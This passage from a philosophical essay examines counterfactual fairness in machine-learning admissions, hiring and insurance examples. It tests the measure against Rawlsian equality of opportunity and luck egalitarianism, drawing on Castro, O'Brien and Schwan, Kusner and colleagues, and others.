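Castro, O'Brien and Schwan adapt their main example, Law School Success, from the same paper. A law school admits applicants if a system predicts that they will average at least 3.7 in their first year, using only their undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score. Jones, a white man with a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 150, gets in with a predicted average of 3.8.

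In the causal model for this case, race, sex and studiousness all influence GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. The test then has three steps:

1. Use what is known about Jones to infer what is not. Given his race, sex, GPA and LSAT score, his studiousness must be 7 out of 10, which is average.
2. Change his race and sex in the model, so that Jones is a Black woman, and keep studiousness at 7.
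3. Recompute the GPA and LSAT score and feed them to the system. The predicted average is now below 3.7, and the school rejects her.

The system is therefore not counterfactually fair. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan stipulate the results of each step rather than calculating them from equations, because they only want to show how the test works.

If the school selected on studiousness instead, it would be counterfactually fair, because neither race nor sex affects studiousness in the model. Kusner and colleagues prove that a system is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that no protected attribute affects. The measure appeals to someone who cares about substantive equality of opportunity because, to satisfy it, the school would move away from merits that some applicants had little chance to develop and towards traits that their group membership did not affect.

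In reality, though, race probably affects studiousness. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan suggest that race may lower a person's wages, and that the resulting stress makes it harder to study. They avoid this problem in their model by defining studiousness as a catch-all for the intrinsic traits that race and sex do not influence. A school cannot directly measure a trait defined that way.

Kusner and colleagues had the same problem with real data, a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex had biased every score in it, so they could not safely use any observed variable. In one model they assumed a hidden trait, knowledge, that did not depend on race or sex, and estimated it from the scores. In another they used the part of each student's GPA and LSAT score that race and sex did not predict. Assuming the first model was true, they then tested two ordinary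 systems, one that used race and sex and one that did not. Changing a student's race changed the predictions of both, but changing sex made hardly any difference. On these data, most of the change in Jones's prospects would come from his race.

Much here depends on the assumption that knowledge is independent of race, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* adds that the user must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. So a law school and its critics could agree on all the admissions data and still disagree about whether its admissions system is counterfactually fair.

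Even if a school can always find some variable that race does not affect, such as studiousness, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan argue that this variable may have nothing to do with merit, and substantive equality of opportunity still requires the school to choose the most meritorious applicants. Rawls's principle has a related difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity gives the example of a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball. Despite her native talent, she is hardly better qualified for the team than a less gifted player who has trained for years. Similarly, an applicant may have done very well considering the obstacles she faced and still be less prepared for law school than someone who faced none.

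### The pre-law course

They also argue that a system can use a relevant variable and be counterfactually fair, yet still violate substantive equality of opportunity. In Law School Success 2, the admissions team knows that race affects grades and LSAT scores, so it looks for something else. Applicants come from two "perfectly integrated" local colleges, only one of which began to offer pre-law courses while these students were there. The team makes passing a pre-law course a determining factor, since anyone who passed should do well in law school. Race makes no difference to who gets in, so the system is counterfactually fair. But it violates substantive equality of opportunity because students at the other college had no opportunity to take the course.

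Integration alone is not enough for the case. A college is integrated, in the ordinary sense, if it has the right mix of students, and that mix can hide causal effects that cancel out. Suppose racial steering sends 20 Black students to the first college who would otherwise have gone to the second, and another 20 the opposite way. Both colleges have the same mix as they would without steering, yet 40 students would have gone to a different college had they been white. Kusner and colleagues reject fairness conditions based on average effects because half of a group could suffer strong discrimination while the other half gained from it.

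Castro and colleagues had closed this gap on their 2021 poster, where the applicants came from two integrated high schools "to which students were randomly assigned", one with good pre-law courses and one with none. Random assignment means that race does not influence which school a student attends. But race could still influence who passes the course: if racism lowers grades in general, it could lower grades in pre-law too. The example must therefore also assume that race makes no difference to who passes, for instance because everyone who is offered the course takes it and passes. With both additions, the counterexample is sound and not far-fetched.

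A defender of counterfactual fairness could still ask why the school should not treat the college an applicant attended as a protected attribute. The system would then fail the test, as it should. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan assume that a good-faith user chooses variables according to the egalitarian principle, and a principle about opportunities to become qualified seems to give some reason to include the college. But they consider a longer list of protected attributes only for luck egalitarianism. For substantive equality of opportunity, they use only demographic groups, as most users of the measure do.

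### The Spanish exam

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use a case called Internship to show that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for substantive equality of opportunity. An employer needs an intern who is fluent in English and Spanish, and gives applicants a Spanish exam. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but only some did. Anyone who took Spanish will pass the exam. Many Hispanic students speak Spanish at home and will pass even if they didn't take the class.

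If a Hispanic student who studied French passes the exam but might well have failed had she not been Hispanic, the exam is not counterfactually fair. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan think that it does not violate substantive equality of opportunity, because everyone had the opportunity to become fluent.

This is right if the principle requires sufficient opportunity, but it is less clear on Rawls's version. Two students with the same talent and ambition both choose French, and only the one who grew up speaking Spanish can get the internship. If the language spoken at home is part of a person's starting place in society, the students' prospects are unequal and the exam violates Rawls's principle too. Rawls sometimes speaks more narrowly of "social class of origin", and on that reading the exam is acceptable, at least if ethnicity and class are unrelated. But then the pre-law course may also be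 acceptable, since the colleges could be equally mixed by class. So only the pre-law counterexample works on the broad reading of Rawls, and only the Spanish one works on the narrow reading. Both work on the version with "sufficient", which Castro, O'Brien and Schwan quote.

Kusner and colleagues also mention variants of counterfactual fairness that allow a protected attribute to influence the prediction along some causal paths but not others, and Carey and Wu describe such path-specific effects as a way to separate fair influences from unfair ones. An employer could permit the path from ethnicity through fluency to the exam score, and Internship would then pass. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test only the version without exemptions. A path-specific measure would handle Internship better, but the employer must first decide which paths are fair, and the causal model does not contain that information.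 To decide, the employer would need something like an egalitarian principle, which fits Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's account of how measures are justified.

### A condition on discrimination

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, accept the Spanish exam as a counterexample to counterfactual fairness. In their version, taken from Castro, Simon fails the exam because he is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, and nobody has treated him unfairly. They conclude that counterfactual fairness fails as a theory of fairness but contains a correct idea about discrimination. On their view, a process discriminates against someone only if that person would have had a different probability of the same treatment in a nearby world where they belonged to a different socially salient group. They call this condition K-discrimination and claim it is necessary but not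 sufficient for wrongful discrimination.

Two cases illustrate the condition. In Machinery, a company installs machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. If one of these women had been a man, she would probably have been taller and more likely to keep her job, so the condition is met. In Aetastopia, only age affects whether a paroled prisoner reoffends, and men and women in the population differ in age. A parole algorithm that uses age therefore favours one sex overall. But changing a prisoner's sex would not change her age or her chance of parole, so Loi and colleagues say she has not suffered discrimination, though the system may be unfair in some other way.

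The condition avoids both the law school and the language counterexamples. Simon meets it without suffering discrimination, which is possible because the condition is necessary for discrimination but not sufficient. The pre-law course does not meet it, and Loi and colleagues say the course may be unfair but is not discriminatory. They read "perfectly integrated" causally, to mean that group membership does not affect a student's probability of attending either college.

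Loi and colleagues' treatment of the pre-law course depends on a narrow sense of "discrimination". Castro, O'Brien and Schwan start from a usage in which every unfair system is wrongfully discriminatory, so if the course is unfair, it is a counterexample to the condition after all. Loi and colleagues can reply that this usage is too broad, and that a name for treatment that depends on one's group is useful. That seems reasonable, but it makes their disagreement with Castro, O'Brien and Schwan largely verbal.

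The condition also rules out a case that many people would call discrimination. A sexist German employer rejects Andrea, an Italian man, because Andrea is a woman's name in Germany. Loi and colleagues say that this wrongs Andrea but does not discriminate against him, because he does not belong to the group the employer wants to exclude. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination covers perceived membership, so it includes this case.

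Loi and colleagues also defend the counterfactuals against the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to ask about the same person with only their race changed. Her argument would undermine the second step of the test on Jones. Loi and colleagues answer that the test changes both race and whatever race causes, while holding society fixed, including the meaning it attaches to race. They accept that some injustices show up only by comparison with a society that has no racial categories, but say that these are not discrimination.

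They describe Castro, O'Brien and Schwan as holding that the project of finding a measure for fairness is "likely impossible and even wrong-headed". "Likely impossible" is a roughly fair report of Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's doubts, though the three leave open whether the project is impossible. "Wrong-headed" goes too far, since they accept each measure in some contexts.

### Losing accuracy

Counterfactual fairness usually makes predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues measured the typical error in predicted first-year grades, using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The error was 0.873 for a system that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. It was 0.918 and 0.929 for the two counterfactually fair systems, about 5 and 6 per cent higher than for the system that used all the data.

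Castro, O'Brien and Schwan advise a school in this position to think less about how much accuracy it is losing and more about why it is losing it. Suppose that passing the pre-law course predicts success almost as well as studiousness does, and that studiousness, as in real life, is not counterfactually fair. By using the course, the school would gain counterfactual fairness while losing almost no accuracy. But if substantive equality of opportunity is the right principle for admissions, the course is unacceptable however small the loss, and the school should look for another system.

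The advice also applies to Kusner and colleagues' figures. They measured error against students' actual first-year grades, which they believed were biased by race and sex. Part of the accuracy their fair systems lost was therefore accuracy at predicting the effects of bias, which a school has little reason to want. The rest of the lost accuracy may matter a good deal, because substantive equality of opportunity requires the school to pick the most meritorious applicants, and a less accurate system does this less well. The advice rules out some systems, but it doesn't settle which to choose when two acceptable ones differ in accuracy.

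### Counterparts and claims

In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, published online in December 2024, Castro rejects Holm's way of applying Broome's principle and offers an alternative based on counterfactuals. On Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a reason, owed to a person, to give that person the good. When the good is indivisible, like a kidney, a lottery can be a partial substitute. Castro points out that a lottery can be fair even if determinism is true and every patient's real chance was zero or one. What matters is that nobody lost because of, say, not having friends at the hospital.

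Castro then reuses Law School Success, replacing studiousness with capability and conscientiousness. The applicant scores 7.5 on both and has the same GPA, LSAT score and predicted average as Jones. Castro calls two applicants counterparts if they match on every variable that protected attributes do not influence. This applicant's Black female counterpart has a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 145. The system predicts an average of 3.5 for her and rejects her.

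This time Castro connects the test to fairness with an explicit assumption, adopted purely for illustration, that a person's claim to a place depends only on capability and conscientiousness. On that assumption, treating counterparts differently is unfair in Broome's sense. He allows that race or sex might sometimes be relevant to a claim, in which case a system could properly be sensitive to them. The theory of claims now determines which influences are wrong, as the mid-level egalitarian principle did in the earlier article. Castro does not return to the pre-law course, but his approach seems to handle it better than the original measure. On his assumption, two equally capable and conscientious applicants from different colleges have equal claims, so the system should not respond to their college, even though college is not a demographic group.

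Castro also takes account of stronger and weaker claims, which counterfactual fairness does not. He suggests considering how easily a mistake could have been avoided. Suppose a school could judge applicants either by the best two of their three LSAT scores or by their parents' education, and both methods are equally accurate overall. A qualified applicant who does badly on the tests by chance could easily have done better, but one whose parents left school early would have been rejected in almost any slightly different circumstances, which is worse for someone with a strong claim. Error rates do not distinguish the two methods. Castro treats them only as evidence of what caused each decision, and he accepts that inferring those causes from them will be inexact.

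## Luck egalitarianism and counterfactual fairness

Rawls's strict version of substantive equality of opportunity still allows people with more native talent to do better than others. Luck egalitarians object that people don't choose their talents any more than they choose their parents. They consider it unfair when anyone is worse off than others through no choice of their own, whether the cause is a bad school, a genetic disease or a lack of marketable abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* connects the idea to Rawls, who compared people's social starting points and biological potential to the results of two lotteries.

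In *Luck egalitarianism*, Brouwer and Kloeg (2024) credit the first account of the view to two 1981 articles by Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", from brute luck, which does not result from such gambles. An investor who loses money on a risk she should have foreseen and could have declined has bad option luck, while someone hurt by lightning out of a clear sky has bad brute luck. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan take luck egalitarians to object only to inequalities that reflect bad brute luck, so nobody would have to compensate the investor. Brouwer and Kloeg add that the view needs a principle of stakes to determine how much a person may lose by a bad choice.

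### Protecting everything unchosen

Binns (2021), in *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, calls counterfactual fairness "a kind of limited luck egalitarianism". One obvious limit is that its list of protected attributes usually contains only demographic ones. A luck egalitarian could extend the list to every feature for which it would be unreasonable to hold a person responsible.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan note that the four researchers who invented counterfactual fairness also saw its affinity with luck egalitarianism. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), by the same four, mentions luck egalitarianism and calls it unfair for people to experience different outcomes "caused by factors outside of their control".

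The extended list creates a difficulty, because choices also have unchosen causes. If upbringing and temperament are protected, and both affect how carefully someone decides, then a system that responds to her decisions also responds to protected attributes. The four researchers are undecided about this. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6 per cent of the women, mainly because more women applied to the most selective departments. Kusner and colleagues judge the gap acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. Loftus and colleagues reply, in effect, that applicants chose under gender norms they had no say in, so the result may still be unfair. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan assume that responsible choices are not protected. Without an assumption like this, a luck egalitarian could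 let a system use almost no facts about people.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan also say the pre-law course shows that counterfactual fairness is not sufficient for luck egalitarianism. The extended list of protected attributes undermines this claim, because it includes the availability of the course, so the law school's system fails the test. The argument against sufficiency therefore requires a different case.

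### Frank, Rita and the meteorite

In Insurance, a bank insures business loans without asking applicants any questions, relying instead on an algorithm that predicts the quality of their future business decisions. Frank and Rita run neighbouring businesses, which they inherited, and neither has any other feasible way to make a living. Frank has a history of foolhardy decisions but will not make another one soon. Rita has a history of responsible decisions but is about to make a foolhardy one. The algorithm predicts both correctly, so the bank insures Frank and turns Rita down. Rita's mistake then causes her to default on a loan. Frank also defaults, because a meteorite hits his business, though it could easily have hit hers. Rita ends up worse off because he has insurance and she doesn't.

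The algorithm is counterfactually fair, because it treats Rita and Frank differently only because of decisions they are responsible for. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan argue that orthodox luck egalitarians would still call the result unfair. This is surprising at first. Rita's loss came from her own mistake, while Frank's came from brute bad luck, which luck egalitarians want to compensate for.

The argument depends on a distinction between judging responsibility locally, by whether a person is responsible for the particular event that made her worse off, and judging it globally, by her whole record of choices. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan defend the global approach with an example that involves no algorithm. Suppose you can help only one of two badly off people. Rick has acted responsibly and is badly off only because of an unpredictable lightning strike. Fionnuala has faced the same choice ten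 times. Option 1 carried a 99 per cent chance of serious harm and a 1 per cent chance of a moderate benefit. Option 2 carried a 99 per cent chance of a trivial benefit and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. She took option 1 nine times, then sensibly took option 2, and one of the ten choices led to the harm that left her badly off.

Fionnuala's first nine choices each carried a 99 per cent risk of harm. Judged locally, it matters which choice harmed her, because she brought the harm on herself if it was the ninth but had done the safest thing open to her if it was the tenth. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan say that orthodox luck egalitarians treat the two versions alike and see no reason of fairness in either to help her rather than Rick. She made the same ten choices in both and had no control over which would hurt her, so if the fairness of her position depended on that, it would depend on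 brute luck. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan call the demand for a causal link between the bad choice and the harm a "weird causal requirement", a phrase they take from a 2001 exchange between Hurley and Arneson. By the same reasoning, it should not matter that Rita's one mistake caused her default while Frank's many mistakes did not cause his.

This reasoning may also imply that ordinary bad option luck is unfair. Just as Fionnuala does not control which gamble hurts her, no gambler controls whether a gamble hurts her at all. If two people make the same ten reckless choices and only one is harmed, their records are identical, so the inequality between them looks unfair when judged globally. Yet it is a case of bad option luck, which Castro, O'Brien and Schwan say luck egalitarians need not compensate. Knight argues in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism* that the reasons for neutralizing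 brute luck extend to some option luck. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan could agree with him and keep Insurance, but they would have to give up part of Dworkin's distinction.

### Segall's dissent

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan know of only one dissenter from the global approach, Shlomi Segall. In a review of Segall's *Equality and Opportunity*, Albertsen (2016) explains that Segall defends a causality requirement, on which people's level of advantage must causally reflect their prudent or imprudent behaviour. By that standard, Rita seems to have no complaint. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan reply that Segall offers an attractive alternative to the orthodox view but does not claim to refute it. They need only show that a well-motivated version of luck egalitarianism condemns the result.

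Segall is less isolated than Castro, O'Brien and Schwan suggest, since Albertsen, who disagrees with him on other points, also accepts a causal requirement. The usual definition favors one too. On its most natural reading, people are worse off "through no choice of their own" when their choices did not cause the disadvantage, and Rita's choice did cause hers. The Insurance case therefore shows that counterfactual fairness is not sufficient for the global version of luck egalitarianism, but on the causal version the bank made the right decision.

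The global version also requires more facts than the case includes. According to the review of *Equality and Opportunity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Segall compares how well off people are over their whole lives. If luck egalitarians judge responsibility by a person's whole record, they should presumably judge welfare that way too, and Frank's past follies may already have harmed him more than Rita's default harms her. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan therefore need to stipulate that the two were equally well off until they defaulted.

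### Drug and accidental equality

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use two new cases to argue that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for luck egalitarianism either. In Drug, a hospital has two doses of a scarce drug and two patients, Alice and Bob, neither of whom is responsible for being ill. The hospital follows an algorithm that predicts which distribution would produce the greatest total health benefit. The predicted best distribution happens to be one dose each, which restores both patients to the same intermediate level of health.

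The algorithm is not counterfactually fair. Patients do not choose how much a drug will help them, and if giving Bob both doses had produced the greatest total benefit, he would have got both. But Alice and Bob end up equally well off, so Castro, O'Brien and Schwan say luck egalitarians have nothing to object to.

That last step relies on asymmetrical luck egalitarianism, which holds that unchosen inequalities are unfair but that equalities never are, however they come about. Segall, who also defends this view, reasons that nobody owes anyone a justification when nobody has an advantage. Symmetrical luck egalitarians object to some equalities too. Franzen (2024), in *What (if anything) is egalitarian about luck egalitarianism?*, imagines Sloppy Sam inheriting enough money to become as well off as Meticulous Mary. On the symmetrical view, their equality is bad because it does not reflect how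 the two have behaved.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan suggest that luck egalitarians may have to accept the asymmetrical view to count as egalitarians. Without it, luck egalitarians seem to care only that people's welfare matches their choices, and equality is a by-product. Franzen agrees and would rename the symmetrical view "responsibilitarianism". Albertsen and Midtgaard (2014), in *Unjust Equalities*, conclude instead that the symmetrical view serves luck egalitarians best.

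The Drug example may still work on some symmetrical views. Larry Temkin, whom Franzen counts among the symmetrical luck egalitarians, accepts luck that makes equally deserving people equally well off. If Alice and Bob are equally deserving, Temkin has no reason to object to each getting one dose. The example requires the asymmetrical view if one of them has been much more reckless in life than the other, or if any influence of brute luck is objectionable even when it leaves people equal.

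### Insurance 2

Insurance 2 avoids this dispute because it ends in an inequality. The bank now uses an algorithm that predicts catastrophes in very small areas. It classifies a catastrophe as likely for Frank's business but not for Rita's, so the bank insures Rita and turns Frank down. A meteorite again hits Frank's business, and Rita defaults because of an uncharacteristic mistake. The algorithm is not counterfactually fair, since the bank would have insured Frank if his business had not been in danger. But Frank has the worse record and ends up worse off, so luck egalitarians who judge globally have no objection, whether or not they ever condemn equalities.

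Many readers will still find it hard to call this result fair. A principle of stakes may explain why. Frank's record might justify some disadvantage, but not the loss of his only livelihood to a meteorite. Insurance 2 depends on the global approach as much as Insurance does. Segall could accept Drug, but his causality requirement rules out both Insurance cases.

### Judging an algorithm by one result

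In all three cases, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan judge the use of an algorithm by how things turned out for two people. One can object that this does not evaluate the algorithm itself, because counterfactual fairness concerns how a system would treat people if the facts about them were different. The hospital's algorithm would have given Bob both doses if he had responded better to them, and a luck egalitarian has reason to worry about that before anyone knows the result. With enough patients, the algorithm would produce inequalities that she condemns. The catastrophe algorithm would reject Rita as readily as Frank if the danger lay on her side of the fence. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan also assume that a good-faith user applies the measure by a fixed rule across many cases, yet they apply the egalitarian principle to a single result.

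Castro, O'Brien and Schwan can answer that luck egalitarianism, as they define it, concerns who is worse off than whom, so anyone who accepts it must care about results. They claim only that luck egalitarians need not object to these algorithms in these circumstances, and they grant that maximizing health generally conflicts with the principle. This answer preserves the logic of Drug and Insurance 2 but weakens the cases, because they then show only that an algorithm that fails the measure can happen to do no harm. An auditor could reasonably want to flag such an algorithm anyway.

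The insurance example is stronger. On their poster, Castro and colleagues left out the meteorite and ended the story when the bank insured Frank and rejected Rita. Insurance is worth having even if one never claims on it, so the decision to give it to the person with the worse record could itself be unfair, whatever happened later.

Binns asks more generally whether anyone should turn overarching political principles into constraints on classifiers, and where justice is supposed to apply. If luck egalitarianism applies only to people's overall shares in life, no single decision by a bank satisfies or violates it, so we should not expect any measure of such decisions to match it.

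### First-time customers

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan stipulate that Frank and Rita are first-time customers. If the bank had known them for years, they say, it could have chosen its variables so that global responsibility drove the decision. The logical point holds without this stipulation. Counterfactual fairness forbids the bank to let unchosen features affect its decisions, but it does not require the bank to consider a customer's whole record. A bank that had known Rita for twenty years could therefore look only at her next decision and still satisfy the measure. The stipulation explains how a conscientious bank might end up considering only that decision, though it makes the case look narrow, since real lenders can often get a new customer's credit history from an outside agency.

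How the algorithm foresees Rita's mistake is less clear. Nothing in her record points to it, so the prediction must rest on something else. If it rests on an illness or a bereavement, the algorithm responds to something she did not choose and is not counterfactually fair on the extended list. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan would have to add that the prediction rests on her choices, such as starting to negotiate a risky contract.

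Castro, O'Brien and Schwan admit that their cases are stylized and do not think users of the measure would often face them. They say a mismatch like the one in Insurance could arise in one-off, high-stakes dealings where nobody is responsible for the background and the algorithm tracks local responsibility. They chose vivid cases to illustrate that luck egalitarians care about more than the causal facts.

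### The cost of learning Spanish

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan return to the Spanish exam in Internship, a much more ordinary case. The exam is not counterfactually fair, but they say a luck egalitarian has no objection to it, because a non-Hispanic student who fails could have taken Spanish and is responsible for not doing so.

A luck egalitarian might object that fluency costs some students a year of work and others nothing. The economist John Roemer proposed measuring effort by a person's rank within their own group, since people in different circumstances do not find effort equally easy. Heidari and her co-authors turn this into a formal condition in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), an early version of their 2019 paper:

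F(· | c, π) = F(· | c′, π)

Here F is the distribution of outcomes under a given policy, c and c′ are any two circumstances, and π is a person's effort rank among people in the same circumstances. People with the same rank must have the same prospects. Suppose two students both chose French and made no effort to learn Spanish, but one grew up speaking Spanish. The exam is unfair by this condition because each student ranks at the bottom of her own group for effort, yet one will pass and the other will probably fail.

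Castro, O'Brien and Schwan could answer that every student had to take a language class anyway, so choosing Spanish would have been little more of a burden than choosing French. Someone who could have avoided a disadvantage so easily is responsible for it, even if others avoid it with no effort. This is a good answer if the students knew what was at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who deliberately cultivates a taste for leisure driving while petrol is cheap, before the price soars. She chose the taste without choosing its later cost. A student who picked French before anyone could have known that employers would want Spanish is in a similar position. On Dworkin's definition, she has not had bad option luck, because she could not have anticipated the risk.
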